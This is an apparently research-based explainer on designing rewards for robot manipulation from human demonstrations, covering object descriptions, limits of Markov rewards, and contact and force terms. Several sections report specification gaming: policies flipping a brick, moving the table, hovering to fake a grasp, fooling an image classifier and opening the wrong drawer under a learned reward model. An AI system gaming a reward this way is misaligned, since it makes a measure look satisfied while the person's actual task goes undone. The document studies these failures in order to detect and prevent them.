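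Two runs that deliver the cup earn the same reward whichever grip the robot uses, but a robot in training may still come to favour one grip. Suppose a delivered cup earns 1, and the cup slips out of the 5-newton grip once in twenty attempts and never out of the 40-newton grip. The gentler grip then earns 0.95 on average and the harder grip earns 1. Training therefore pushes the robot towards the harder grip, even if that grip cracks cups, because a cracked cup still earns 1 when it is delivered.

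A more detailed φ leaves fewer runs tied. The table compares five robot runs with a demonstration in which a person lifts a cup by its handle with 5 newtons, carries it over a plate and sets it on a saucer. Each column keeps everything in the columns to its left and adds something.

| Robot's run | Cup's final position | Plus relations along the way | Plus full path | Plus contact points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
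| Same path, by the handle, 5 N | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Same path, by the handle, 40 N | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Same path, by the rim, 5 N | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Higher arc over the plate, by the handle | Same | Same | Different | Different |
| Slid around the plate, then lifted onto the saucer | Same | Different | Different | Different |

All five runs earn the same reward as the demonstration when φ includes only the final position, and two still do when it includes the path and the contact points. A contact point records where a finger touches the cup but not how hard it presses. Rewarding a match to the path also lowers the score of the run with the higher arc, which the person might not have minded.

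The description can also lose detail partway through a run. *DeVI* (2026), a method that trains policies to imitate generated videos of people handling objects, tracks points on the parts of an object visible in the first frame. When an object turned quickly and those parts went out of view, the tracker lost the points or drifted. In four videos, no point met the stricter of the method's visibility thresholds for a time, so the object term of the reward carried little information. A policy for handling a camera still succeeded because the reward also included the person's movement and a contact term.

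### When the order of events is the task

Some tasks depend only on objects, but no reward based only on the objects' current state can express them. Suppose the robot must push the block to the mark and then back to where it started. For simplicity, assume the block has only these two positions and the robot makes two moves. The reward is *a* when the block is at the start and *b* when it is at the mark.

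| What the block does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Stays at the start | a + γa |
| Goes to the mark and back (the task) | b + γa |
| Goes to the mark and stays | b + γb |

The second run scores higher than the first only if b is greater than a, and higher than the third only if a is greater than b, so no values of a and b make it score higher than both. Rewarding the move from the mark back to the start would solve the two-move version, but in a longer episode the robot could collect that reward on every extra round trip.

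Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) proved a general version of this limit in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward can depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The paper defines a task in three ways, as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of whole runs, and shows that each definition includes tasks that no Markov reward can express. One is "always move the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position.

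In another of their examples, there are two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. No reward works, as we can show for an agent that visits the states in turn. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and y₁ and y₂ the rewards for the same actions in the second. The acceptable policies earn x₁ + y₂ and x₂ + y₁, while the unacceptable ones earn x₁ + y₁ and x₂ + y₂. Both pairs have the same total, so the acceptable policies cannot both earn more than both unacceptable ones.

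Such tasks also turn up in random samples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, most with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward. Their algorithms efficiently find a suitable reward when one exists and report when none does. Abel and colleagues also showed that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them, even if the environments share the same states and actions. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express certain kinds of task.

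Adding memory to the state lets the reward identify a completed round trip. Suppose m is 0 until the block reaches the mark and 1 from then on, and the reward is 1 whenever the block is at the start with m = 1. The three runs in the table then earn 0, γ and 0. The waypoint number in X-Sim's reward marks the stage of the task in the same way. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that enlarging the state similarly resolves one of the 2021 counterexamples.

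A reward can also score the whole history, though Abel and colleagues doubt that such rewards are practical to learn in general, because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with length. Temporal logic is a more compact way to do this. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of roughly 150 methods for checking robot behaviour, describes how an engineer writes the required events and their timing as a formula, and software scores a run by the margin by which it satisfies or violates the formula. If the gripper must close within 25 cm of the table, closing at 5 cm scores higher than closing at 20 cm, and closing at 30 cm scores below zero.

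A stage marker or a formula about the cup's path would not distinguish the 5-newton grip from the 40-newton one, because each is calculated from the history of φ, which is the same in both runs.

### What the description leaves out

What φ loses falls into a few kinds, and each one allows a bad run to tie with a good one.

| Missing from φ | What the person wants | What can score the same |
|---|---|---|
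| The agent's state | The arm folds back after placing the cup | The arm stays stretched across the table where people sit |
| Forces | A grip of 5 N | A grip of 40 N |
| An object not on the list | The vase beside the cup stays upright | The robot's elbow knocks the vase over |
| A property nobody measures, such as temperature, damage or contents | The cup with tea in it reaches the saucer | An identical empty cup reaches the saucer |
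| The reference frame | The block slides along the table | The table moves and carries the block with it |

Leaving an object off the list can make damaging it score higher than avoiding it, not just equally. Suppose a glass stands between the block and the mark, and the reward at each step is minus the block's distance from the mark. The total is higher the sooner the block arrives, so pushing straight through the glass scores better than going around it. To prevent this, φ must include the glass, and r must penalize breaking it by more than the reward lost by taking the detour.

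### The brick and the table

The two best-known examples of robots earning an object-based reward without doing the task date from 2017 and 2018. Both used simulated arms and hand-written rewards.

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues trained an arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. The arm earned a reward of 1 for stacking and 0.25 for the intermediate step of grasping. They counted the brick as grasped once it was at least 3 cm above the table, because they assumed the arm must then be holding it. One version they tried while designing the reward measured the height from the wrong point on the brick, and the robot learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explain in *Specification gaming* (2020) that the point was on the brick's underside, which rises when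 the brick turns over.

The robot's observations included the position and orientation of both bricks, which were enough to tell flipping from lifting, but the grasping reward used only the height of one point. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a fuller specification of stacking would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues also describe a robot that avoided stacking because it would have lost the grasping reward before receiving any reward for the stack. Their finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

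In the table case, an arm had to slide a block to a target position and moved the table instead. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of such incidents, credits the report to Chopra in 2018 and gives the environment as FetchPush, a standard simulated pushing task. According to the Farama Foundation's documentation for its current version of FetchPush, the reward depends only on the distance between the block and its target, and the task succeeds when that distance is less than 5 cm. If the target is fixed in the room, dragging the table can bring the block to it just as well as pushing the block can.

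Measuring the block's position relative to a mark painted on the table would prevent this, because the mark would move with the table. But every choice of reference frame gives some different outcomes the same reward. If the reference is a loose coaster, the robot can get the full reward by moving the coaster to the block instead of the block to the coaster.

Krakovna and colleagues call exploited simulator errors, such as the wrong friction that Human2Sim2Robot's policies relied on, a "failure of abstraction", in which the designer assumes something about the world without noticing. The brick and table rewards also fit this description, because their designers assumed that a brick high up must be held and that the table would stay in place.

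Policies have also exploited the way success was judged from images. In a 2017 experiment, people rated clips of a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes this case among 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. The public list includes a 2019 case in which no person judged success. A robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward came from a classifier trained to recognise images of the goal. The robot learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier assign a probability of 1.0 to success when the object was not on the marker.

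### Opening the wrong drawer

A case from October 2026 is harder to notice because the robot was also getting better at its task. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that scores a run from eight camera frames and a written instruction. They labelled every run using the simulator's record of the drawers, which Robometer did not receive. They then ran the trained policies on a real Franka arm, 120 times for each row of the table with real-arm figures.

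| Reward used in training | Success, simulated | Wrong drawer, simulated | Success, real arm | Wrong drawer, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| RoboReward-8B, another reward model | 23.1% | 25.7% | – | – |
| The simulator's completion signal | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on altered images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

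"Wrong drawer" counts runs that opened the upper drawer but not the middle one. Someone who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training with Robometer was working.

Robometer did give successes a slightly higher average score than wrong-drawer runs, 0.64 against 0.61. But most of the starting policy's failures accomplished very little and scored low, so the average over all runs was only 0.32. Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that penalises departures from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under such a penalty gives each run τ a probability proportional to

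π₀(τ) · exp(r(τ)/β),

where β is the strength of the penalty. When β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average reward is above the average for all runs. Successes were 0.32 above it and wrong-drawer runs 0.29 above it, so both increased at the expense of runs that did nothing much.

The formula suggests a test that needs no training. The designer runs the starting policy, labels the outcomes, and checks whether the wrong-object runs score above the runs they could replace. This takes 120 to 512 runs, compared with 5,040 for one round of training. The test's predictions held in all nine of the researchers' studies, and the researchers made seven of them before training. But the test can detect only the kinds of failure that someone thought to label, and a person labelling from video would probably miss a grip of 40 newtons.

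The camera images given to Robometer showed which drawer had opened, but the network in effect reduced them to "a drawer opened". When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to runs that opened the middle one.

To fix this, they re-rendered the frames of each simulated run with every object that the instruction did not name in its starting place, then sent the new frames to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then looked like doing nothing, and the average score for doing so fell from 0.61 to 0.19. A simpler rule, which cancelled the reward whenever an unnamed object moved, failed because the robot also nudged the other drawers in successful runs.

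The repair stops the robot from earning reward with the wrong object, but the reward no longer reflects side effects. A run that opens the middle drawer and also pulls out the upper one looks perfect once the software has put the upper drawer back. After training with the altered images, the share of runs that opened the upper drawer, whether or not they succeeded, was 4.7 percentage points higher than before. Wrong-drawer failures account for only 1.9 of those points, and successful runs that also disturbed the upper drawer account for the rest. The overall rise only just exceeds its margin of error of 4.1 points. Training on the simulator's completion signal, which also has no penalty for disturbing the upper drawer, produced a similar rise of 5.0 points.

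Robometer works from whole images, so these experiments do not show how reliable a reward built on point tracks or bounding boxes would be. Wan and colleagues find that robotics researchers have hardly studied how far a policy can be trained against a learned checker before the checker's scores stop reflecting how well the policy does the task.

### Misleading cues and missing causes

The main argument for leaving the agent out of the reward is that its appearance and movements are often misleading. VIP's reward led a robot to copy the gripper's final position over a cloth it had not folded. Several of the 27 reward models that Liang, Lin and colleagues tested gave credit to robots that had made the movements of a task without any effect. Neither error can occur if the reward doesn't include the gripper. Bobu and colleagues describe the general problem: a network trained on raw observations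 may rely on features that happen to accompany success in the training data, and then fail when conditions change.

The defence works for features that merely accompany success, but not for features that are part of it, and the two can look the same in a set of videos. A feature is part of the task if changing it alone can change the true reward r*(agent, objects). If the person moving the cup had worn a red sleeve instead of a blue one, r* would have been the same, so the sleeve is only a cue. Squeezing the cup until it cracked would have lowered r*, so the grip is part of the task.

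Luo and colleagues made a change of this kind in a stacking task, where the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block and leave a similar cube alone. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with the cube from one of the two positions, whichever cube that was. With the similar cube in that position, training raised the share of wrong stacks from 20% to 69%. When the researchers swapped the cubes, the same training eliminated wrong stacks and raised success above 80%. A test of only the second layout would have made the reward look sound. The misleading cue was the position of an object, so removing the robot from the images would not have helped.

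Videos of successes alone often can't show which features make them successes and which merely accompany them. Suppose that in each of 50 videos, a person wearing a blue sleeve grips a cup gently and delivers it. A reward for delivering the cup fits these videos perfectly, but so does a reward for delivering it in a blue sleeve, or one for delivering it with a gentle grip. A success in a red sleeve would rule out the blue-sleeve reward, and a success with a hard grip would rule out the gentle-grip reward. No number of gentle successes can confirm the gentle-grip reward. If 50 people all grip gently when they could easily have squeezed, that is some evidence that gentleness matters, but they may instead have gripped gently because it takes less effort.

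Confirming the third reward requires a failure that differs from the successes only in the grip. Luo and colleagues recommend adding examples of this type to the training data for reward models, using runs in which the robot performs the right action on the wrong object. Bobu and colleagues see the choice of representation as a decision about where to put human effort. People have to supply enough varied data to expose misleading cues if the robot learns from everything it observes, whereas a designer who picks the features has to know in advance which ones matter.

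Leaving the agent out of φ means deciding, before any data are collected, to treat everything about the agent as a cue, and more videos can't correct that decision if it was wrong. Suppose we add a 51st video to the 50, in which the person delivers the cup along the same path but cracks it, and label it a failure. If φ holds only the cup's position, all 51 videos have the same description, so a model trained to predict success from φ can do no better than give each video, including the one with the cracked cup, a success probability of 50/51.

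## Tasks that depend on how the effect is produced

To penalise the 40-newton grip, a designer can describe the cup in more detail, for example by including the force on its surface, or make the reward depend on the robot's body again. The first option carries over to other robots more easily, because a force on the cup means the same thing whatever applies it. A reward based on fingertip positions is useless for a robot with a suction gripper.

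A richer description of the objects is enough if the person would be just as satisfied with a robot that had a completely different body but moved every object in the same way and pressed on each one with the same forces in the same places. Otherwise, the reward has to describe the robot as well.

### Four kinds of task

| What matters besides the result | Example | Is a richer object description enough? | What φ needs |
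|---|---|---|---|
| The movement itself | Signing, dancing | No | The agent's hands, joints or posture |
| Contact or force | Wiping a board | Yes | The stain that remains, and any scratches |
| Contact or force | Massaging a back | Yes, with a pressure sensor | The pressure on each part of the back |
| Contact or force | Picking a peach | Yes, with a force sensor | The force on the skin |
| A norm | Offering a knife handle first | Yes | The knife's direction relative to the receiver |
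| A norm | Serving cake without touching it | No | Which part of the agent touches the cake |
| Risk along the route | Carrying a full cup past a laptop | Yes | The laptop, the cup's path and tilt, and its contents |

A robot using sign language moves no objects, so a reward based on objects gives every sign the same score as holding still. The reward has to include the shape and movement of the hands, and a two-fingered gripper cannot form most of the handshapes.

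Tasks that involve force differ in how soon the force has a visible effect, if it has one. A robot that presses too lightly when wiping a whiteboard leaves some of the ink, so a reward for the share of ink removed already favours enough pressure. A bruise on a peach is also a property of the object, but it may appear only after the episode has ended, so the reward has to measure the force on the skin instead. A massage may have no visible effect, so the task has to be defined by the pressure on the person's back, which a camera does not measure.

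A designer can write the rule for handing someone a knife handle-first as a relation between objects. If u is the unit vector from the blade to the handle and v is the unit vector from the knife to the receiver, the reward can include u·v. This term is 1 when the handle points straight at the receiver, 0 when the knife lies sideways and −1 when the blade points at the receiver. It applies to any robot that can hold a knife.

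Serving cake is different, because tongs and bare fingers can move a slice along the same path with the same forces. The reward has to include what touched the cake. A yes-or-no value for whether the hand touched it is enough, and most robots can supply that. But whether touching is acceptable may depend on the kind of hand, since people who object to bare fingers might accept a freshly washed steel gripper.

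The reward can subtract a penalty whenever a full cup is above the laptop. Copying the person's route would also keep the cup away, but it would rule out other safe routes. The reward doesn't need a separate term for the robot's elbow, because the laptop would also move if the elbow knocked it.

### Contact terms for robot hands

Recent work on putting the agent back mostly concerns robot hands with five fingers. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *DONIC*, trained one policy to control two simulated hands so that an object moves as it did in a person's hands. They argue that tracking the object does not settle how the hands should support its motion. If one hand steadies a box while the other turns it, the box's path doesn't show which hand did which. Apart from a constant factor, their reward is

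r = 0.25 r_hand + 0.45 r_object + 0.15 r_contact + 0.15 r_hold.

The hand term compares the robot's wrists and fingers with the person's, after software has converted the person's pose to the robot's joints. The object term compares position, rotation and velocity. The last two terms cover only the fingertips that touched the object at that moment in the demonstration. If there are n of them, and δᵢ is fingertip i's distance from the object in metres,

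r_contact = (1/n) Σ [½ exp(−30δᵢ) + ½ αᵢ] and r_hold = (1/n) Σ αᵢ.

Here αᵢ is 1 if the fingertip is within 3 cm of the object and the force on it exceeds 0.5 newtons, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the person held a cup between thumb and index finger, and the robot's thumb touches the cup while its index finger hovers 2 cm away. The thumb contributes 1 to the first sum and the index finger contributes ½ exp(−0.6), or about 0.27, so r_contact is 0.64 and r_hold is 0.5. Both rise when the index finger makes contact.

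The method computes these terms for each hand and averages them over the hands that should be touching the object, so a slip of the left hand does not cancel the right hand's reward. The contact terms stop applying once the person lets go, which removes the incentive that kept the robot from releasing its grip in the toy test by Oiu and colleagues.

DONIC succeeded on 87% of 53 new motions with familiar objects and 57% of 164 motions with new objects, compared with 9% and 12% for the better of two earlier systems. These rates partly measure how closely the hands matched the person's, because the success test averages the object's position error with the wrists' and accepts an average of up to 10 cm. An object 16 cm off its path therefore meets the position requirement if the wrists are within 4 cm of theirs. The new objects were almost 16 cm off on average.

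Sun and colleagues did not test the reward without its contact terms. Their closest test removed only the 3 cm condition, so that a fingertip pressing on the table could count as touching the object. Successes fell from 46 to 43 on the set of 53 motions and from 94 to 80 on the set of 164. The second drop is better evidence that the condition helps, but neither shows how much the contact terms contribute together.

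Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HandMimicX*, did test their reward with the added terms removed. Their system learns from one video and keeps a snapshot of the person's hand at the moment it first touches the object. The snapshot supplies three terms. The contact term counts how many regions of the robot's hand are close to the object, out of those that correspond to the regions the person used:

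r_contact = Σ [dᵢ < ε],

where dᵢ is region i's distance from the object and ε is a threshold. The gesture term is

r_gesture = exp(−β Σ ‖v − v*‖),

where each v runs from the robot's palm to one of its finger joints, v* is the matching arrow from the person's converted hand pose, and β sets how strict the match is. The third term penalises differences in the hand's position and rotation relative to the object. The rest of the reward covers approaching the object and moving it to target poses.

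| Simulated task | Full reward | Without the snapshot terms |
|---|---|---|
| Hang umbrella | 83.9% | 64.1% |
| Turn spray bottle upright | 81.9% | 64.5% |
| Move cup to rack | 84.9% | 69.7% |
| Hammer nail | 90.5% | 78.3% |
| Lift pepper | 87.8% | 75.9% |
| Sweep debris | 85.7% | 79.4% |
| Place eggplant in basket | 92.9% | 92.5% |
| Stack bowls | 75.2% | 76.6% |
| Average | 85.4% | 75.1% |

An attempt counted as a success if the object reached five random target poses in a row, regardless of the hand's pose, so the gains show that the snapshot works as guidance. They are large for the umbrella and the spray bottle, where a poor grip could make later movements difficult, and absent for the eggplant and the bowls. A reward for following the person's whole hand movement brought no such gain on the plate task of Lum and colleagues.

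Gao and colleagues also want hands that look natural, but they show this only in pictures. They removed the three terms together, so we can't tell from the experiment which one matters. On a real arm, the full system succeeded in 57 of 80 trials.

*FlashDexRetarget* does without contact labels. Recorded hand motions often leave a gap where the person was really touching the object, and a fixed distance threshold would then record no contact. The fingertip term is instead

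r_interaction = ⅕ Σ exp(−max(0, d_f − d_f*) / 0.01),

where d_f is robot fingertip f's distance from the object in metres and d_f* is the distance of the person's. A fingertip 1 cm farther away than the person's earns 0.37 of its maximum, while closing a gap that the recording left open costs nothing.

In that study's learning curves, removing the fingertip term slowed training and reduced the number of motions the robot reproduced. Removing the reward on the object's surface points and tracking the object's pose with an older method hurt performance more. Each change also removed the corresponding measurements from the policy's input, so the curves don't isolate the effect of the rewards.

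The same study suggests that a robot can move an object correctly even when its hand moves quite differently from the person's. An earlier system, DexMachina, kept the object within 3 cm and 30° of its path in 16 of 50 motions, but the hand also stayed near the person's in only 6 of those. *FlashDexRetarget* met both criteria in 43 of the 50.

None of these contact terms would distinguish between the two cups. DONIC's terms reach their maximum once a fingertip touches the object with more than 0.5 newtons, so 40 newtons earns the same reward as 5. The other two systems measure distance, which does not change when a finger presses harder on a rigid cup.

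### Learning force from people

Video of an object's motion also doesn't show how hard the object is being gripped, because the motion depends on the total force and the forces from the two sides of a grip cancel out. If two fingers press on opposite sides of a cup with a force N each, and μ is the friction coefficient, the cup stays up as long as 2μN is at least its weight. With μ = 0.5, a cup weighing 3 newtons needs at least 3 newtons from each finger, and it moves the same way at 5 newtons as at 40. The video therefore gives only a lower limit on the grip force, unless the cup visibly bends or cracks.

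*FEEL (Force-Enhanced Egocentric Learning)* (2026) pairs video with readings from force-sensing gloves and trains networks to predict force from the images. This prediction can work when the force leaves a visible trace, or when the object and action make a certain force likely.

Adeniji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Force*, measured the force directly. A person did each task 30 times in a glove with a magnetic sensor under the thumb, while two cameras recorded the hand and objects. From these recordings, a policy learned to predict where the hand should go and how hard it should press. The robot, a Franka arm with a two-jaw gripper, carried the same kind of sensor on one jaw. Before each new movement, a controller adjusted the gripper by

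Δg = k(F̂ − F)

until the measured force F was close to the predicted force F̂. The gripper closes further when F is too low and opens slightly when it is too high.

| Task | Tracks predicted force | Gripper fully open or closed | Gripper copies the gap between thumb and finger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put soft bread on plate | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Take one plastic cup off a stack | 9 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
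| Put egg in pot | 13 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Put bag of crisps on plate | 10 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Twist off bottle cap | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

The open-or-closed gripper crushed the bread, the egg and the crisps, and lifted all three cups at once. But it did nearly as well on the bottle cap, which is rigid. Both alternatives received the glove's force readings as input, so the advantage came from giving the robot a force to aim for. In a simpler test with bread, the robot succeeded in all ten attempts both with and without force readings in the policy's input.

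The force-tracking method succeeded in 21 of 75 trials when trained on demonstrations given by remote control of the robot, compared with 58 when trained on the glove demonstrations. The researchers describe the force signals from remote control as less reliable than those from the glove, whose wearer can feel the egg.

*GIFT* (Sarusi, 2026) provides something close to the two-cup comparison on real hardware. A person wearing a force-sensing glove repeatedly grasped and held a plastic cup. Two policies learned from the same recordings, one with the fingertip forces as input and the other with zeros in their place. Both held the cup in all 25 of their trials, but the median grip force was 1.20 newtons with force input and 2.55 newtons without it.

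The robot hand had no touch sensors. Software estimated the force from the motors' electric current,

i_contact = i_measured − i_free(q),

where i_free(q) is the current that the hand needs to reach position q with nothing in it, and a calibration converts the difference to newtons. The newton figures are approximate, and the test covered one cup in one place. Sarusi also does not compare the robot's grip with the person's, because different instruments measured them. The result is good evidence that force readings make the grip gentler, but it doesn't show that the robot grips as gently as the person did.

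Giving the policy force readings as input helped here, although it did not protect the bread in *Feel the Force*. One likely reason is that Sarusi's policy could close the fingers by any amount, whereas a gripper that can only be open or shut cannot squeeze less in response to a force reading. Adeniji and colleagues blame their adjustable gripper's failures on the imprecise conversion from finger gap to jaw opening.

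Force can also help a robot do a task that is defined only by its result, such as erasing ink from a whiteboard. In *OSMO*, Yin, Qi and colleagues (2025) put the same tactile glove on a person and then on a robot hand, and trained policies on 140 demonstrations of wiping a whiteboard. The robot erased 72% of the marker ink on average with vision and touch, compared with 56% with vision alone. There were only 12 trials per policy and the results varied by about 30 percentage points, so chance could account for much of this gap. The change in how the robot failed is more convincing. With vision alone it often pressed too lightly or lost the sponge, and these failures disappeared when touch was added.

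All of these systems imitate demonstrations and use no reward, but a designer could put the same measurements into one, for example by adding

r_force = −|F_robot − F_person|.

If the person held the cup with 5 newtons, the gentle run scores 0 on this term and the hard run scores −35. Computing the term requires demonstrations from people wearing gloves, which existing videos don't provide.

In *Learning Visual-Tactile Dexterous Manipulation From Human Videos with Simulated Interaction* (Chen, Ruan and colleagues, 2026), a system called Dex-X reconstructs the motion from video, and a physics simulator calculates the contact forces as a robot hand practises it. The reward includes terms for approaching the object, fingertip force (weight 3) and avoiding slips (weight 1.5). The weights on hand and wrist tracking add up to about 21, compared with about 15 for tracking the object throughout the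 motion.

Chen and colleagues tested removing touch from the robot's inputs, but did not test removing the contact terms from the reward. Without touch input, average success in simulation fell from 58% to 45%, and the real robot's success at picking up a cube fell from 28 to 11 of 30 attempts. A robot can therefore learn to use touch from simulated forces, but these forces come from the robot's own hand in the simulator and don't show how gently the person held the object.

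### What each term assumes about the body

Every reward term that reintroduces the hand assumes that the robot's body resembles the person's in some respect. DONIC needs fingertips that correspond to the person's, and HandMimicX needs matching hand regions and finger joints. Describing contact relative to the object avoids most of these requirements.

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration*, describe contacts by what they could do to the object. A force f at a point p produces a wrench, w = (f, p × f), which combines three numbers for the push with three for the twist. Their system, CHORD, checks many directions b and calculates for each

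σ(b) = max b·w,

the strongest push or twist in that direction that any single contact could provide with a force of fixed size. The reward falls where the robot's σ differs from the person's by more than a set tolerance. Further penalties apply when the robot touches a part that the person did not, or misses one that the person touched.

Suppose a person opens a box by pushing up on the underside of the lid with a thumb, and the robot puts its finger on the lid's front edge, 1 cm away. A reward for touching the same place would be near its maximum. But if we ignore friction, the thumb can push the lid up with strength 1 and the finger with strength 0, so the wrench reward is much lower.

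The experiments support this reasoning. Across 60 simulated tasks, by the harder of two success measures, CHORD succeeded 89% of the time with the wrench reward, 78% with a reward for contact positions only and 61% with no contact reward. These are averages of three training runs, which varied by about 3 to 6 percentage points. *FlashDexRetarget* reports that CHORD did much worse than the distance-based method, but its tests used a different learning algorithm to train CHORD from the one Zhu and colleagues describe, so they provide little evidence about the wrench reward itself.

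The next table applies each type of term to the cup. The middle columns show whether the score changes when only the grip force changes, or when the grip moves from the handle to the rim with the same fingers touching the cup.

| Term | Stated on | 5 N or 40 N | Handle or rim | With a two-jaw gripper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain fingertips touch the object | Hand | Same | Same | Someone must match jaws to fingers |
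| Fingertips are as close as the person's | Hand | Same | Same | Three of the five distances have no counterpart |
| Finger joints match the person's gesture | Hand | Same | May differ | No counterpart |
| The hand has the same pose relative to the object | Both | Same | Different | Works if the gripper can approach from the same side |
| Contacts are at the same points on the object | Object | Same | Different | Works for points the jaws can reach |
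| Contacts could apply the same forces and torques | Object | Same | Different | Works, with a lower score for abilities the gripper lacks |
| The measured force is the same | Object | Different | Same | Works with a force sensor or a calibrated motor |

The terms defined on the object transfer better to a gripper, but most of them still don't detect the hard squeeze. Zhu and colleagues give every force the same magnitude because their demonstrations contain no force measurements and because magnitudes transfer poorly between bodies and from simulation to reality. A reward that covers both the handle and the 5 newtons needs one term for where the contacts are and another for how hard they press.

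The wrench term can also show that a gripper lacks an ability the person had. Two small, hard jaw tips cannot twist an object about the line that joins them, so a full cup held between them may swing and spill. A thumb and two fingers can usually prevent this. The gripper's σ in that direction is zero, which lowers the reward even though the reward is not defined in terms of fingers. The reward falls by the same amount for a wooden block, even though its swinging is harmless.

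Most of this has not yet been tested on grippers. The experiments with DONIC, HandMimicX and *FlashDexRetarget* all used five-fingered hands, and *FlashDexRetarget* trained a separate policy for each of its two hands. *Feel the Force* did transfer from a human hand to a gripper, but it had to reduce the hand to a pinch, which would not capture a push with the palm. It sets the robot's position to the midpoint between the person's thumb and index fingertips, treats the gripper as closed when those fingertips are less than 7 cm apart, and represents all the force with one number.

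Even the same force in newtons can affect an object differently depending on the hand that applies it. Suppose a person holds a peach with the thumb pressing at 4 newtons against four fingers at 1 newton each. If a robot gripper presses with one jaw at 4 newtons to match the thumb, the opposite jaw also applies 4 newtons, all on one spot. If that jaw's pad is the size of a fingertip, the pressure there is four times as high as under each finger, and the peach may bruise even though the gripper matches the thumb's measured force. A limit on the pressure at any point of the peach's skin would suit both the hand and the gripper, but a single sensor under the thumb isn't enough to set that limit because it doesn't record how the fingers shared the load.
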